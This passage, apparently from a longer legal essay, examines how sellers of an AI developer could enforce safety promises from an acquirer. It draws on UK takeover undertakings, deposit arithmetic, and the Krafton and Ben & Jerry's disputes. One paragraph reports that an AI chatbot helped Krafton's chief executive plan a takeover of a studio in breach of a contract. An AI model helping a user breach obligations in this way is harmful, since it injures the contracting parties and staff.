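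The agreement can also name an outside evaluator. Under the 1999 Act, the evaluator would have the same remedies as a party. Once it had told the acquirer that it assented to the term, the parties could not remove the term without its consent, unless the contract allowed them to. Standard contracts often include wording that allows this, which the sellers' lawyers would have to delete. The evaluator might still be reluctant to sue a company that pays its fees and controls its access to models. The agreement could also name safety staff as a class. They would probably notice a breach sooner, but the acquirer could dismiss them.

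### What UK bidders must say about their plans

A regulator does not depend on the acquirer for its income or appointment. In UK public takeovers, the Takeover Panel can enforce some promises itself, under rules prompted by two disputes.

In its 2009 bid for the chocolate maker Cadbury, the US company Kraft said it believed it could keep open the Somerdale factory near Bristol, which Cadbury planned to close. Kraft announced the closure within weeks of completing the purchase. The Panel publicly criticised Kraft but did not fine it, and the factory closed in 2011, as City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* recounts. According to Fortune (2016), the closure eliminated 400 jobs. In 2014 another US company, Pfizer, tried to buy the drug maker AstraZeneca and described its pledges on research and UK jobs as binding. Under the rules at that time, a "material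 change of circumstances" would have released Pfizer from those pledges.

The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) divides bidders' statements into post-offer undertakings and post-offer intention statements, under rules that took effect in January 2015. In an intention statement, a bidder describes what it intends to do after the takeover. The statement must be accurate when made and have reasonable grounds. If the bidder changes course during the next 12 months, or another period it specified, it must consult the Panel and normally announce what it did differently and why. The change itself does not breach the Takeover Code, though it may lead the Panel to investigate whether the original statement was honest.

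In a post-offer undertaking, a bidder *commits* itself to a course of action. Undertakings are voluntary, but every bidder must make intention statements, and the Takeover Panel's *Statements of Intention and Related Matters* (2017) extended what these must cover. Since January 2018, a bidder has had to state its plans for the target's research and development when it announces a firm offer. It must also disclose any material change it expects in the balance of employees' skills and functions, such as the share of staff who work in research. A bidder that planned to move half of an AI developer's safety researchers into product teams would probably have to disclose this while shareholders could still refuse to sell, and could not just promise to review the business later. After 12 months, a bidder must publicly confirm whether it did what it said it would.

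HSF Kramer's *UK Takeover Panel update on its expectations* (2024) says the Panel will also consider financial advisers' role when it examines whether an intention statement met the standard. Once the offer is over, advisers are not responsible for making their former client keep an undertaking.

### The drafting standard for an undertaking

A bidder must consult the Panel before giving an undertaking. It must identify the statement as a post-offer undertaking, specify how long the undertaking lasts or when it will finish what it has promised, and state any conditions prominently. The terms must be "specific and precise", easy to understand and objectively assessable. They must not depend on the subjective judgements of the bidder or its directors.

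The same standard applies to exceptions. The Panel does not accept a general exception for a material change of circumstances, directors' fiduciary duties or unspecified "force majeure" (events beyond a party's control). A bidder may include an exception for events that the Panel agrees have made performance impossible, but not for events that have only made it harder. The bidder may also be able to name a financial trigger if it specifies the calculation in detail. It needs the Panel's consent before relying on any exception and may not cause the triggering event itself.

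Because undertakings are voluntary, the Panel rejected a suggestion that bidders should only have to use "all reasonable efforts" to keep them. An acquirer that promised 10% of its computing power for safety and delivered 9% would be in breach however hard it had tried. The rules set no maximum length for undertakings, but the Panel expects those of more than five years to be very rare and would ask for assurances that they were lawful.

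These rules apply to schemes of arrangement as well as takeover offers (Conventus Law, 2016). They do not cover promises that identified people can enforce themselves, such as a contract with a foundation. A bidder that prefers such a contract must consult the Panel first, and the Panel may decide that an undertaking would be more suitable. If the Panel allows the contract, the bidder will normally have to tell shareholders that the Panel cannot enforce it.

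### Reports, the supervisor and the court

After the takeover, the acquirer must report to the Panel on its compliance at least once a year. Its board approves each report, a director signs it, and since 2018 the acquirer has had to publish all or part of it.

The Panel can also require the acquirer to appoint and pay an independent supervisor. The Panel approves the supervisor's identity and terms, and the supervisor acts on the Panel's behalf and reports directly to it. The rules require supervisors to have the skills the job needs, so a technical evaluator could probably supervise an undertaking about AI models. Travers Smith's *Forget about the price tag* describes appointing a supervisor as typical, but the Panel can do without one if it can monitor the promise itself.

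If the acquirer breaks an undertaking or seems likely to, the Panel can order it to comply and can apply to the High Court, or in Scotland the Court of Session. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 955* (2006), the court may make "any order it thinks fit to secure compliance" if there has been a breach or there is a "reasonable likelihood" of one. For example, if a supervisor learned that the acquirer had scheduled a model's release without the safety committee's consent, the Panel could seek an order stopping the release. The Panel regards its powers as most effective before a breach. Once an acquirer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, no court can recall the copies.

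Section 955 bars everyone except the Panel from seeking an injunction to enforce the Code. Section 956, reproduced in *No action for breach of statutory duty etc* (2006), also rules out private claims for breach of statutory duty. The sellers, employees and safety committee can complain to the Panel, but if it does nothing, they have little recourse beyond a difficult application for judicial review.

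The Panel has rarely gone to court. Wedlake Bell's *Court enforces Takeover Panel ruling* (2018) describes the Panel's first application under section 955, against Dave King, the chairman of Rangers football club's parent company. The Panel had found that he and others acting together had bought enough shares that he was required to make an offer to the other shareholders. King argued that he had no money to fund an offer, but the Court of Session ordered him to make one at 20p a share.

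In the second case, decided in November 2024, the High Court judge Briggs (2024) ordered three former executives of the property company MWB to pay about £44.8 million in compensation and costs for secretly gaining control of it. Two were already bankrupt and the third said he could not pay. The Scottish judges had thought courts would refuse an order only in rare cases. Briggs preferred to weigh all the circumstances, but gave little weight to inability to pay, because otherwise people could arrange their finances to escape the rules.

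The Panel did not seek to enforce a post-offer undertaking in either case. The judges' support for its decisions suggests that it would probably get an order against an acquirer that had clearly broken one. However, the Panel received the complaint about MWB in December 2011, began formal proceedings 11 years later and obtained the court order almost two years after that. The executives' deception may have caused much of the delay, and annual reports and a supervisor make such deception harder. Even so, a five-year safety undertaking could expire before a slow dispute reached a judge.

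### SoftBank and ARM

The Japanese investment group SoftBank gave the first post-offer undertakings in 2016, when it bought the British chip designer ARM for £24.4 billion through a scheme of arrangement. Within five years it had to at least double ARM's UK workforce and increase the number of employees elsewhere. It also had to keep the headquarters in Cambridge for that period and maintain the proportion of technical staff. According to City A.M., ARM had 1,749 UK employees on 5 September 2016, of whom 76.7% were technical, so SoftBank needed at least 3,498 by autumn 2021. The undertakings were unconditional, and the accountancy firm Grant Thornton supervised them.

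The first annual report showed rapid hiring, although some of the new ARM employees had transferred from elsewhere in SoftBank. The rules allowed this, according to ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out*. With a year to go, the company was still 490 people short (Manners, 2020, *Arm committed to hire 490 UK staff by September next year*). It reached the target in 2021 with more than 3,500 employees.

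Arm cut about 700 UK jobs in 2022, after its planned sale to the US chipmaker Nvidia fell through. UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022) puts this at about 40% of the jobs added under the undertaking. City A.M.'s headline, *Chip designer Arm’s workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise*, exaggerates the fall, which was from about 3,500 to 2,800, or a fifth. SoftBank did not break its promise, which required a certain number of employees at the end of five years and nothing afterwards. Under a similar promise, the acquirer of an AI developer could rebuild a safety team just before the deadline and dismiss it just after. Regular checks would prevent the delay in rebuilding, but keeping the team past the deadline would require a longer promise.

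### Melrose and GKN

SoftBank had the support of ARM's board, but Melrose, a company that buys and restructures manufacturers, gave undertakings in 2018 during a hostile offer of about £8 billion for the engineering group GKN. Politicians feared that Melrose would break up GKN, a defence supplier. Melrose promised to keep its headquarters and stock market listing in the UK, have a majority of UK-resident directors, let GKN's aerospace and automotive businesses keep using the GKN name, and maintain research spending.

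Melrose undertook to spend a set share of GKN's sales on research, and its final report, Melrose (2024), confirms that GKN spent at least 2.2% of its sales on research and development from 2019 to 2023. Accountants already measure sales and research spending, so the Panel did not have to judge the quality of the research or whether GKN was still inventive. The previous year, Melrose (2023) reported that it had complied with its other undertakings, which had by then expired.

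According to its *Confirmation of Post-Offer Undertakings*, Melrose also promised not to merge into another company or place a new holding company above itself. Without those terms, it could have kept the named company in Britain while moving control abroad.

The undertakings protected only what they listed. London South East's *Melrose has made no commitments over Driveline future* reported that GKN complained that Melrose had promised to keep the aerospace business until April 2023 but had said nothing about keeping Driveline, GKN's car parts business. In April 2023 Melrose split off its automotive operations into a new listed company, Dowlais.

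### Comcast and Sky

The US media group Comcast bought the broadcaster Sky in 2018 for £30.6 billion, after competing with 21st Century Fox. The main public concern was whether a new owner would interfere with Sky News. According to Financier Worldwide's *The emergence of post-offer undertakings under the Takeover Code* (2019), Comcast committed to a minimum annual budget for the channel, set up an editorial board for it and promised not to buy a controlling interest in a UK newspaper publisher. It also promised to keep Sky's headquarters in Greater London.

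Of the three sets of terms, these are the closest to what an AI developer would want, because they combine guaranteed money with a body meant to exercise independent judgement inside the company. The undertakings lasted five years, but on completion Comcast signed a deed poll that extended the funding and editorial promises to ten. Travers Smith had reported that Comcast would give longer commitments to Sky News's independent directors because those commitments went beyond what suited an undertaking. The Panel could enforce the promises for the first five years, but after that enforcement depends on the deed's beneficiaries.

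By June 2019, only SoftBank, Melrose and Comcast had given post-offer undertakings. HSF Kramer, which advised the Panel on the first undertaking, had predicted they would remain rare. All three bidders bought large companies under political scrutiny, as the buyer of a leading AI developer would. SoftBank's purchase of ARM and Melrose's purchase of GKN show that acquirers can keep measurable promises for five years under supervision, but not what the Panel would do if an acquirer refused.

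### Could a safety promise be precise enough?

Of the three promises in the example sale, "responsible development" would fail the Panel's test. The computing promise could pass, with Melrose's percentage as a model, but the testing period would matter. If the acquirer has to average 10% over five years and its total computing stays constant, it can devote no computing to safety for four years and 50% in the fifth. A quarterly test would prevent this. The undertaking would also need a list of qualifying projects or an outside body to decide which projects qualify, because accountants have no standard category for safety computing.

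The risk threshold is the difficult part of the release promise. A promise not to release models that the acquirer considers dangerous would depend on the acquirer's own judgement, which the rules forbid. They do not expressly forbid reliance on someone else's judgement, so an undertaking could require written consent from a named committee, or a published test result from a named evaluator, before anyone outside the company gets access to a model. The supervisor would then only have to check whether the document existed and predated the release. The Panel might still object if the committee had no stated criteria, and the undertaking would have to specify who would replace departing members.

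When Nvidia tried to buy ARM, it offered the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), commitments about its future conduct to address competition concerns. In 2021, the CMA's *NVIDIA Arm Executive Summary of the Report* found considerable risks that the commitments would be hard to specify, easy to circumvent, and difficult to monitor and enforce, partly because the offer was technical and the contracts and markets were complex and still changing. The CMA had to be confident at an early stage that the promises would solve the problem, which is a stricter test than whether they are better than nothing. But its concern about circumvention applies equally to AI. A promise should cover the acquirer's whole group, because if it covers only models released by the target, the acquirer can have another company in the group train the next model with the target's researchers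 and code.

### An undertaking to the court

A scheme of arrangement offers another possible route, because it also involves a judge. The bidder is usually not a party to the scheme, so at the final hearing its lawyers commonly undertake to the court that it will be bound by the scheme and pay for the shares. Breaking an undertaking to the court is contempt, like disobeying an order, and can lead to fines or the seizure of assets.

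A bidder could in principle add a safety promise. English courts have accepted long-lasting undertakings when companies reduced their capital, for example to keep money aside until certain creditors had been paid. A judge can also accept a voluntary undertaking that goes beyond what the judge could have ordered.

But the judge at a scheme hearing is there to protect shareholders, who are about to be paid and leave. The judge may see no reason to accept a five-year promise for the public's benefit, particularly if the Panel could enforce the same promise. Courts do not monitor compliance, so the undertaking would have to let a foundation return to court. It would also have to be precise enough to support a finding of contempt. The acquirer could ask the court to release it from the undertaking if circumstances changed. Such an undertaking seems to be untested for safety promises, and it would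 not work for a takeover offer or an ordinary Delaware merger.

### Money held at risk

The parties can also make breach expensive. In an ordinary sale, the buyer may keep part of the price for a time, called a holdback, in case it has claims against the sellers. To secure the acquirer's promises, the money has to come from the acquirer. It could place a sum with an independent agent, who would return it after five years if the acquirer had kept its promises and otherwise pay it to a foundation.

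Suppose that releasing a model without consent is worth $2 billion to the acquirer, and that the chance of losing the deposit is 60%. With $500 million on deposit, the expected loss is 0.6 × $500 million, or $300 million, so an acquirer that cares only about money breaks the promise. It would do so even if enforcement were certain, because $500 million is still less than the $2 billion gain. To deter it, the deposit must be more than $2 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $3.33 billion, which is two thirds of the $5 billion price.

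This assumes that the acquirer keeps the $2 billion even when it loses the deposit. If enforcement also stops the release in time, the acquirer gains only in the other 40% of cases, so its expected gain is 0.4 × $2 billion, or $800 million. A deposit of just over $1.33 billion is then enough, which is $2 billion less than when enforcement doesn't stop the release.

Better monitoring can also reduce the deposit needed. The 60% might be the product of an 80% chance that someone detects the breach, a 90% chance that the enforcer sues and an 83% chance that it wins. If a supervisor made detection certain, the overall chance would rise to about 75%, and the first deposit could fall from $3.33 billion to about $2.7 billion.

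Large deposits are costly. If tying up $3.33 billion costs the acquirer 3% a year more than the deposit earns, it loses about $100 million a year, or $500 million over five years. It might reduce its bid by that amount, which is $5 for each of the developer's 100 million shares. Returning the money in five yearly instalments would be cheaper, but only a fifth would remain at risk in the final year.

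The sellers should not receive a forfeited deposit, because they would then profit from a breach and have less reason to prevent one. A deposit far larger than anyone's loss may also be an unenforceable penalty. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause under which the seller of an advertising business lost later instalments of the price if he broke a promise not to compete. The court asked whether the clause protected a legitimate interest and whether its effect was out of all proportion to that interest. A public benefit corporation could argue that its charter gives it such an interest in safety. Delaware courts focus more on whether the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, which would be hard to show for $3.33 billion.

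### When the acquirer sells the developer

If the acquirer later sells the developer, the new owner has made no such promises. The acquirer is still bound by its contract but no longer controls the models. If the developer also made the promises itself, those promises still bind it after its shares are sold, but a buyer of its assets can take the models free of both sets of promises.

The Panel's rules have a similar gap. An acquirer that gave an undertaking remains bound if another company takes it over. An undertaking by the target does not bind a later bidder for the target unless that bidder adopts it as its own. SoftBank agreed to sell ARM to Nvidia in September 2020, when its undertakings had a year left to run. If the sale had closed quickly, SoftBank would still have had to answer to the Panel for 3,498 UK jobs at a company Nvidia controlled. SoftBank had also agreed to have ARM give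 undertakings on UK jobs and the headquarters, so the Panel could have pursued ARM directly.

The UK government dealt with resale separately when Melrose bought GKN. According to *GKN takeover cleared after MoD secures undertakings*, Melrose could not sell the aerospace business for at least five years without the government's consent. It also had to give the Ministry of Defence early notice of possible buyers for any business involved in national security.

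Private sellers can write a comparable restriction into the agreement, forbidding the acquirer from transferring the developer's shares, models or weights unless the buyer first signs the same promises in favour of the same foundation. The agent can keep the acquirer's deposit until the buyer has replaced it. If the foundation learns of a sale in time, it can ask a court to block the sale, and a buyer that knowingly goes ahead may be liable for inducing a breach of contract. The restriction should also cover exclusive licences, because an acquirer could otherwise give another company control of a model without selling anything.

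## When will a court order an acquirer to keep its promise?

A foundation that sues the acquirer for halving the computing power given to safety work would get little from damages. It needs an order for specific performance to restore the computing power. Its chances of getting one depend heavily on which law governs the promise, and English and Delaware judges approach the question differently.

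### The English test

An English judge first asks whether damages would be an adequate remedy. They are inadequate if they would be only nominal, as they were for the coal merchant's estate in *Beswick*. Even then, the judge has discretion to refuse an order, and usually refuses if the promise is vague, requires someone's personal service, or would need ongoing court supervision.

The leading case on supervision, *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), concerned a supermarket in a Sheffield shopping centre. Argyll had a 35-year lease that required it to keep the shop open during usual trading hours. In 1995, with 19 years of the lease left, it closed the shop, which was losing money. Argyll admitted the breach and agreed to pay damages, but the landlord wanted the shop open because a large supermarket brings customers to the smaller shops around it. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll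 to trade until 2014 unless it found another tenant first.

The House of Lords unanimously reversed that order. Lord Hoffmann's concern about supervision was that the parties might return to court repeatedly. A judge would have to rule each time they disagreed about whether Argyll was trading properly, and the only sanction would be contempt, which he thought too severe for disputes about running a business. He distinguished an order to carry on an activity from an order to achieve a result, such as repairing a building, where the judge can inspect the finished work. The lease also did not specify what kind of retail trade Argyll had to carry on. Complying might have cost Argyll far more than the closure cost the landlord, in which case the landlord could have demanded a high price to release Argyll from the order. An order would also have forced two hostile companies to keep dealing with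 each other for years, whereas damages would end the dispute.

Most of this reasoning would help an acquirer that wanted to stop funding safety research, but one passage might help the sellers. Lord Hoffmann distinguished some Victorian cases in which railway companies took land and then refused to build the stations they had promised the landowners. He saw a personal breach of faith in those cases, but not in a dispute between two companies with purely financial interests. Sellers who turned down $60 a share and accepted $50 and safety promises instead could argue that they resemble the landowners.

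English judges are much more willing to enforce a promise *not* to do something than a promise to do something. Under *Doherty v Allman* (1878), a court will normally grant an injunction against breaking a clear negative promise without asking whether damages would be enough. Rewording a positive promise as a negative one does not help. An order "not to close the supermarket" would have failed too, because judges look at what an order would require in practice.

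In *Quadrant v Hutchison*, the Court of Appeal held that a contract cannot take away the judge's discretion over whether to order specific performance.

### The Delaware test

The Delaware test starts from similar principles. As Vice Chancellor Will (2026) set out in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, damages must be inadequate, the contract must be valid, the claimant must be ready, willing and able to perform its own side, and the balance of fairness between the parties must favour an order. The claimant often has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

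The two systems differ on clauses in which the parties agree to specific performance. A Delaware judge retains discretion but will enforce such a clause unless the party in breach gives a persuasive, case-specific reason not to. Delaware courts give similar weight to a clause stating that any breach would cause irreparable damage. If the contract contains both clauses, an acquirer that breaks a promise has to explain why the court should not order it to perform.

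Delaware judges have worried about having to supervise the performance they order. In 1968, in *Northern Delaware Industrial Development v Bliss*, the Court of Chancery refused to order a contractor rebuilding a steel mill to hire 300 more workers for a night shift. Even if the contract had provided for specific performance, the court might still have refused, because it would have had to oversee a large construction project.

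Parties can choose Delaware law even if neither is a Delaware company. In the Krafton case, the buyer was South Korean and the target was a California corporation. The sellers of a private English developer could make the same choice.

### Krafton's promise to a game studio

Unknown Worlds, the studio that made the game *Subnautica*, had 43 employees in nine countries when its founders looked for an investor. More than 30 companies responded. The founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, did not need to sell and cared more about making games in their own way than about the price. In October 2021 they chose Krafton, which paid $500 million for the whole company and agreed to pay up to $250 million more as an earnout.

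The earnout depended on the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025. Krafton owed the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to a limit of $250 million, which the earnout would reach at revenue of about $150 million. Between those two revenue figures, each extra dollar of sales cost Krafton $2.12 more than it brought in. Krafton therefore had a reason to delay a successful game until the period was over.

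The sellers' main protection was a promise that Cleveland, McGuire and the chief executive, Ted Gill, would keep "operational control" of the studio in all material respects, including its budget, staff and launch dates, for as long as any one of them worked there. They needed Krafton's consent only for listed matters, such as taking on debt or licensing intellectual property. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or a felony. The agreement also contained both of the clauses that Delaware courts respect.

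By mid-2025 the studio was preparing an early version of *Subnautica 2* for release in August. Krafton forecast a likely earnout of $191.8 million, according to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared he would look like a "pushover". His legal team warned him that dismissing the three managers for cause would not cancel the earnout. Kim then asked an AI chatbot for advice, and it helped him plan a takeover of the studio. Krafton followed most of the chatbot's advice.

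Krafton locked the studio out of Steam, the online shop where the studio sold its games. On 1 July 2025 Krafton dismissed all three managers, saying they intended to release the game too early. It replaced them on the studio's board, and the new directors resolved that nobody could release the game without a majority board vote.

Fortis, the sellers' representative, sued, and the court held a three-day trial in November. By then Krafton had dropped its original reason for the dismissals and argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three managers had downloaded large amounts of company data. The judge found that Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles, and that the managers had taken the data to protect the studio's work and promptly returned it. She concluded that Krafton had broken the agreement both by dismissing the managers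 and by taking control.

### What the judge ordered and what she refused

Krafton argued that the sellers really wanted money, so damages would be enough. Will disagreed, because the sellers had bargained for creative control, including control over the launch, and a later payment could not replace it. On 16 March 2026 she ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill as chief executive with full operational control and to restore his access to Steam immediately. She also made the board's resolution ineffective wherever it restricted his rights, and barred Krafton from using the studio's board, "or any other corporate lever", to get around the control clause or obstruct Gill's decisions about the launch.

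Gill had been out of his job for 258 days, so the judge extended his period of control by the same length of time and moved the earnout deadline from 31 December 2025 to 15 September 2026. Fortis kept its option to add six more months. Without the extension, Krafton could have reinstated Gill after the earnout deadline had passed.

The court did not reinstate the founders. Cleveland had been working at most four hours a week, and the control clause required only one of the three to remain employed. The court also refused to return the managers to the studio's board, because the agreement gave them no right to seats and Krafton, as the only shareholder, could elect anyone it liked. Sellers of an AI developer who want a safety director to keep a board seat therefore need to write that right into the agreement.

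The Delaware decision differs most from *Argyll* on the relationship between the parties. Lord Hoffmann saw continuing hostility as a reason to refuse an order. The Delaware judge accepted that Gill's return would cause tension, but said this did not excuse a breach and that both sides would have to act in good faith. Her order also avoided much of the supervision that worried Lord Hoffmann, because the agreement let Gill, rather than the court, decide whether the game was ready.

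### How the Krafton case ended

The parties were back in court within days. In a filing on 20 March, the managers accused Krafton of leaking a release date to the press to constrain Gill (Bloomberg Law, *Subnautica Developers Say Krafton Press Leak Defied Court Ruling*, 2026). Krafton replied that the date came from an internal note by the studio's outgoing interim head. According to Particle.news' *Subnautica 2 Dispute Moves On After Executives Withdraw Sanctions Request*, the managers then withdrew their request to hold Krafton in contempt. The judge never had to decide whether announcing a date broke her order, but this was the kind of follow-up dispute that Lord Hoffmann had predicted.

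The game came out in May and sold more than four million copies. The judge had left a second phase to decide whether Krafton had deliberately reduced the earnout and how much it owed, but that phase never took place. Fortis withdrew the suit on 30 June after settling for a confidential amount, according to Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds*. Because the case settled, no appeal court has reviewed the order.

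The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026) reported that Krafton settled by agreeing to pay bonuses to everyone at the studio, including recent hires, and that Gill agreed to leave. He gave up control fifteen weeks after the court had restored it. The settlement may have been good for the staff, but in a sale with safety promises, a similar one would remove the protection the lawsuit had won, unless someone other than the sellers had to consent.

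### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Unilever's promise when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was closer to what an AI developer might want, because it protected a social mission and had no end date. The 2000 merger agreement, which the company's co-founder filed in court with his declaration (Cohen, 2022, *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*), set a price of $43.60 a share and gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only at the written request of a majority of them.

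This arrangement had real effects for two decades. The directors and Ben & Jerry's Foundation say in a court brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), that the board prevented a factory closure and resisted cheaper ingredients. The brief also quotes Unilever's former chief counsel as saying of the independent board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The company's charitable foundation received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years.

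Relations broke down after Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the brand's rights in the area to a local company without the board's consent. In July 2022 the independent directors sued, for themselves and in the company's name, and asked the court to block the sale while the case continued. A federal judge in New York refused in August. He found that the directors had not shown irreparable harm, because their fear that customers would be confused about the brand's position was too speculative. The two sides settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make several payments, including $2 million a year for at least ten years to a supplier that works with Palestinian farmers.

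The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza. They later added claims that the company had stopped criticism of President Trump and forced out the chief executive for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. Within days Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a retroactive limit of nine years. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The directors argue that the new rules amounted to removing them without the written request that the 2000 agreement requires. Magnum and Unilever reply that they lawfully amended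 the bylaws, the company's internal rules. The agreement left room for this argument because it protected directors from removal but allowed bylaw changes through the ordinary process.

Judge Castel's ruling of 21 August 2026 was mostly about who may sue. He dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported. Ben & Jerry's was a party to the merger agreement but its independent directors were not, so they had sued in the company's name. They argued that otherwise only Unilever or a chief executive it appointed could enforce Unilever's promises. The judge acknowledged a tension in the agreement but held that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing for the company, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben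 & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026).

The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. They can also sue on their own behalf over payments due under the 2022 settlement, which names them as parties. The case therefore gives some support to making each member of a safety committee a party to the deal agreement.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they provided the governance that the merger agreement requires (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

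Fortis could sue Krafton on behalf of the studio's sellers without the studio's permission, which avoided the problem that defeated most of the Ben & Jerry's claims. In the Ben & Jerry's case, Judge Castel did not decide whether a court can order a parent company to respect a social mission, so his ruling is weak evidence that such an order is impossible. The ruling does show that a case can end before a judge decides that question.

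### Damages for broken promises of effort

Another Fortis case concerned an acquirer's promise to try. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion. It agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached regulatory and sales milestones, and promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach them. The agreement measured those efforts against Johnson & Johnson's efforts on its own priority devices.

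Johnson & Johnson instead put Auris's main robot into a contest with a robot of its own that was already in development, then combined the two projects. Auris's robot missed its milestones. Fortis sued in 2020, and in September 2024 the Court of Chancery found both breach of contract and fraud and awarded more than $1 billion. By then, no court could usefully order Johnson & Johnson to develop the robot as it had promised in 2019. The milestone payments also gave the judge a basis for calculating the loss.

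On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of that decision but reversed part of it. One milestone depended on a particular route to regulatory approval, which the regulator later ruled out. The lower court had held that Johnson & Johnson had an implied duty to try another route. The Supreme Court refused to add that duty to the contract and sent the damages back for recalculation. A safety promise that names a single test or evaluator could fail in the same way, so the agreement should specify a replacement in case the test becomes obsolete or the evaluator closes.

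The case suggests that a court can enforce a vaguely worded promise if it has a standard to apply, which the judge found here in the comparison with Johnson & Johnson's own devices. But damages this large depend on payments that the sellers lost, and a safety promise usually has no payments attached.

### The three promises in court

The promise not to release without the committee's consent is the easiest of the three to enforce, because it forbids an action rather than requiring one. An English judge could grant an injunction for the rest of the five years and would only have to check whether the committee had consented. A Delaware judge could do the same, and could probably extend the period to replace time lost through a breach. The sellers' representative or the foundation could ask for the order, as could the Takeover Panel if the promise was a post-offer undertaking.

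Getting an order before the trial is harder, and the release may be only days away. An English court normally requires a claimant who wants an interim injunction to promise to compensate the defendant if the claim later fails. Suppose each day of delay costs the acquirer $10 million. The foundation's $25 million would cover two and a half days, but in a case as long as Krafton's it could owe $2.58 billion. Courts usually do not demand this promise from a public authority enforcing the law, which would help the Panel. US courts can require a bond for the same purpose, but many deal agreements state that neither side will ask for one. The sellers should include such a clause, and in England should also ask the acquirer to limit the compensation it could claim.

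A court order to respect the committee would not stop the acquirer from replacing the committee's members. The Ben & Jerry's dispute suggests that the agreement should specify the members' terms, who is eligible, and who appoints them, and forbid the acquirer from changing any of these without the foundation's consent.

An English court would probably hesitate to order an acquirer to devote ten per cent of its research computing to safety for five years, because the acquirer would have to carry on an activity and the parties could disagree every quarter about what counts as safety research. The foundation would do better to ask for an order to keep 5,000 processors available to the safety team, since the judge would not have to assess what the researchers did with them. In *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum*, during the 1973 oil crisis, an English judge ordered a supplier to keep delivering petrol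 to a company that could not buy it elsewhere. By analogy, a court might make the narrower order, particularly if the safety team cannot rent equivalent processors.

The Krafton case in Delaware suggests giving a named person control of the processors. If the agreement put the head of safety in charge of that 10%, with a budget and the right to choose projects, a judge could restore that person's authority after a breach. If the safety team had received 2,500 processors instead of 5,000 for six months, the judge could also order the acquirer to provide 7,500 for the next six. No court appears to have made an order of this kind for computing, and the acquirer could argue against one if it had already committed the capacity to customers.

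The claimant should again be the foundation or the sellers' representative, since the head of safety would be suing an employer.

Neither court is likely to enforce a promise of "responsible development", whoever asks for the order and however long it would last, because the promise is too vague. A comparison like the one in the Auris agreement would make it more specific. The acquirer could promise to test the target's models at least as thoroughly as its own most advanced models, using a written list of tests. A court could then order the acquirer to run a missing test before a release. The agreement would also need a minimum standard, since the comparison would achieve little if the acquirer tested its own models badly.

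### Does the Krafton ruling carry over to an AI developer?

The sellers in the Krafton case had up to $250 million at stake, which gave them a reason to sue at once and pay for an expedited trial. A foundation would have no such financial incentive. But the sellers' financial interest also made a court order harder to justify, because Krafton used it to argue that damages would be enough, and the judge had to explain why they were not. An acquirer could hardly make that argument against a foundation that wants a dangerous model withheld and has no claim to any revenue.

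The time limit matters more. The judge knew when the earnout period was due to end and could extend it by an exact number of days, so she was not being asked to leave Gill in charge indefinitely. A five-year safety promise is longer but still has an end, whereas enforcing a permanent one like Ben & Jerry's would require a court to divide control of a company with no date for review. The *Argyll* order would have lasted 19 years, which made the landlord's case harder.

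Size also favours an acquirer. Unknown Worlds could make and sell its game with little help from Krafton once it had access to Steam again. But a frontier developer may rely on its new owner's data centres, security staff and customers, and its models may run inside the owner's other products. If the release promise delayed a model that a dozen of those products depended on, the acquirer would argue that the harm to its business outweighed the harm to the claimant. The sellers can answer that the acquirer knew of this risk when it signed. That answer is stronger in Delaware, where judges start from what the parties agreed, than in England.

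Another difference is that the order allowed Gill to release a product that Krafton was holding back, whereas a safety committee would be asking a judge to stop a release, perhaps of a model that the acquirer's own experts considered safe. The judge would not need to settle that disagreement if the agreement gave the decision to the committee, just as the judge in Krafton's case did not need to decide whether *Subnautica 2* was ready. But Krafton's chief executive had left evidence of his motives in chatbot conversations, while a more careful acquirer would have test results and a plausible explanation for its actions.

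The ruling therefore applies best to a promise that gives named people control over a specific decision for a fixed number of years and includes a clause agreeing to specific performance. The release promise can meet that description. The case is much less helpful for enforcing a general duty to keep a developer true to its mission, and it is still one trial judge's decision.

### What an order cannot prevent

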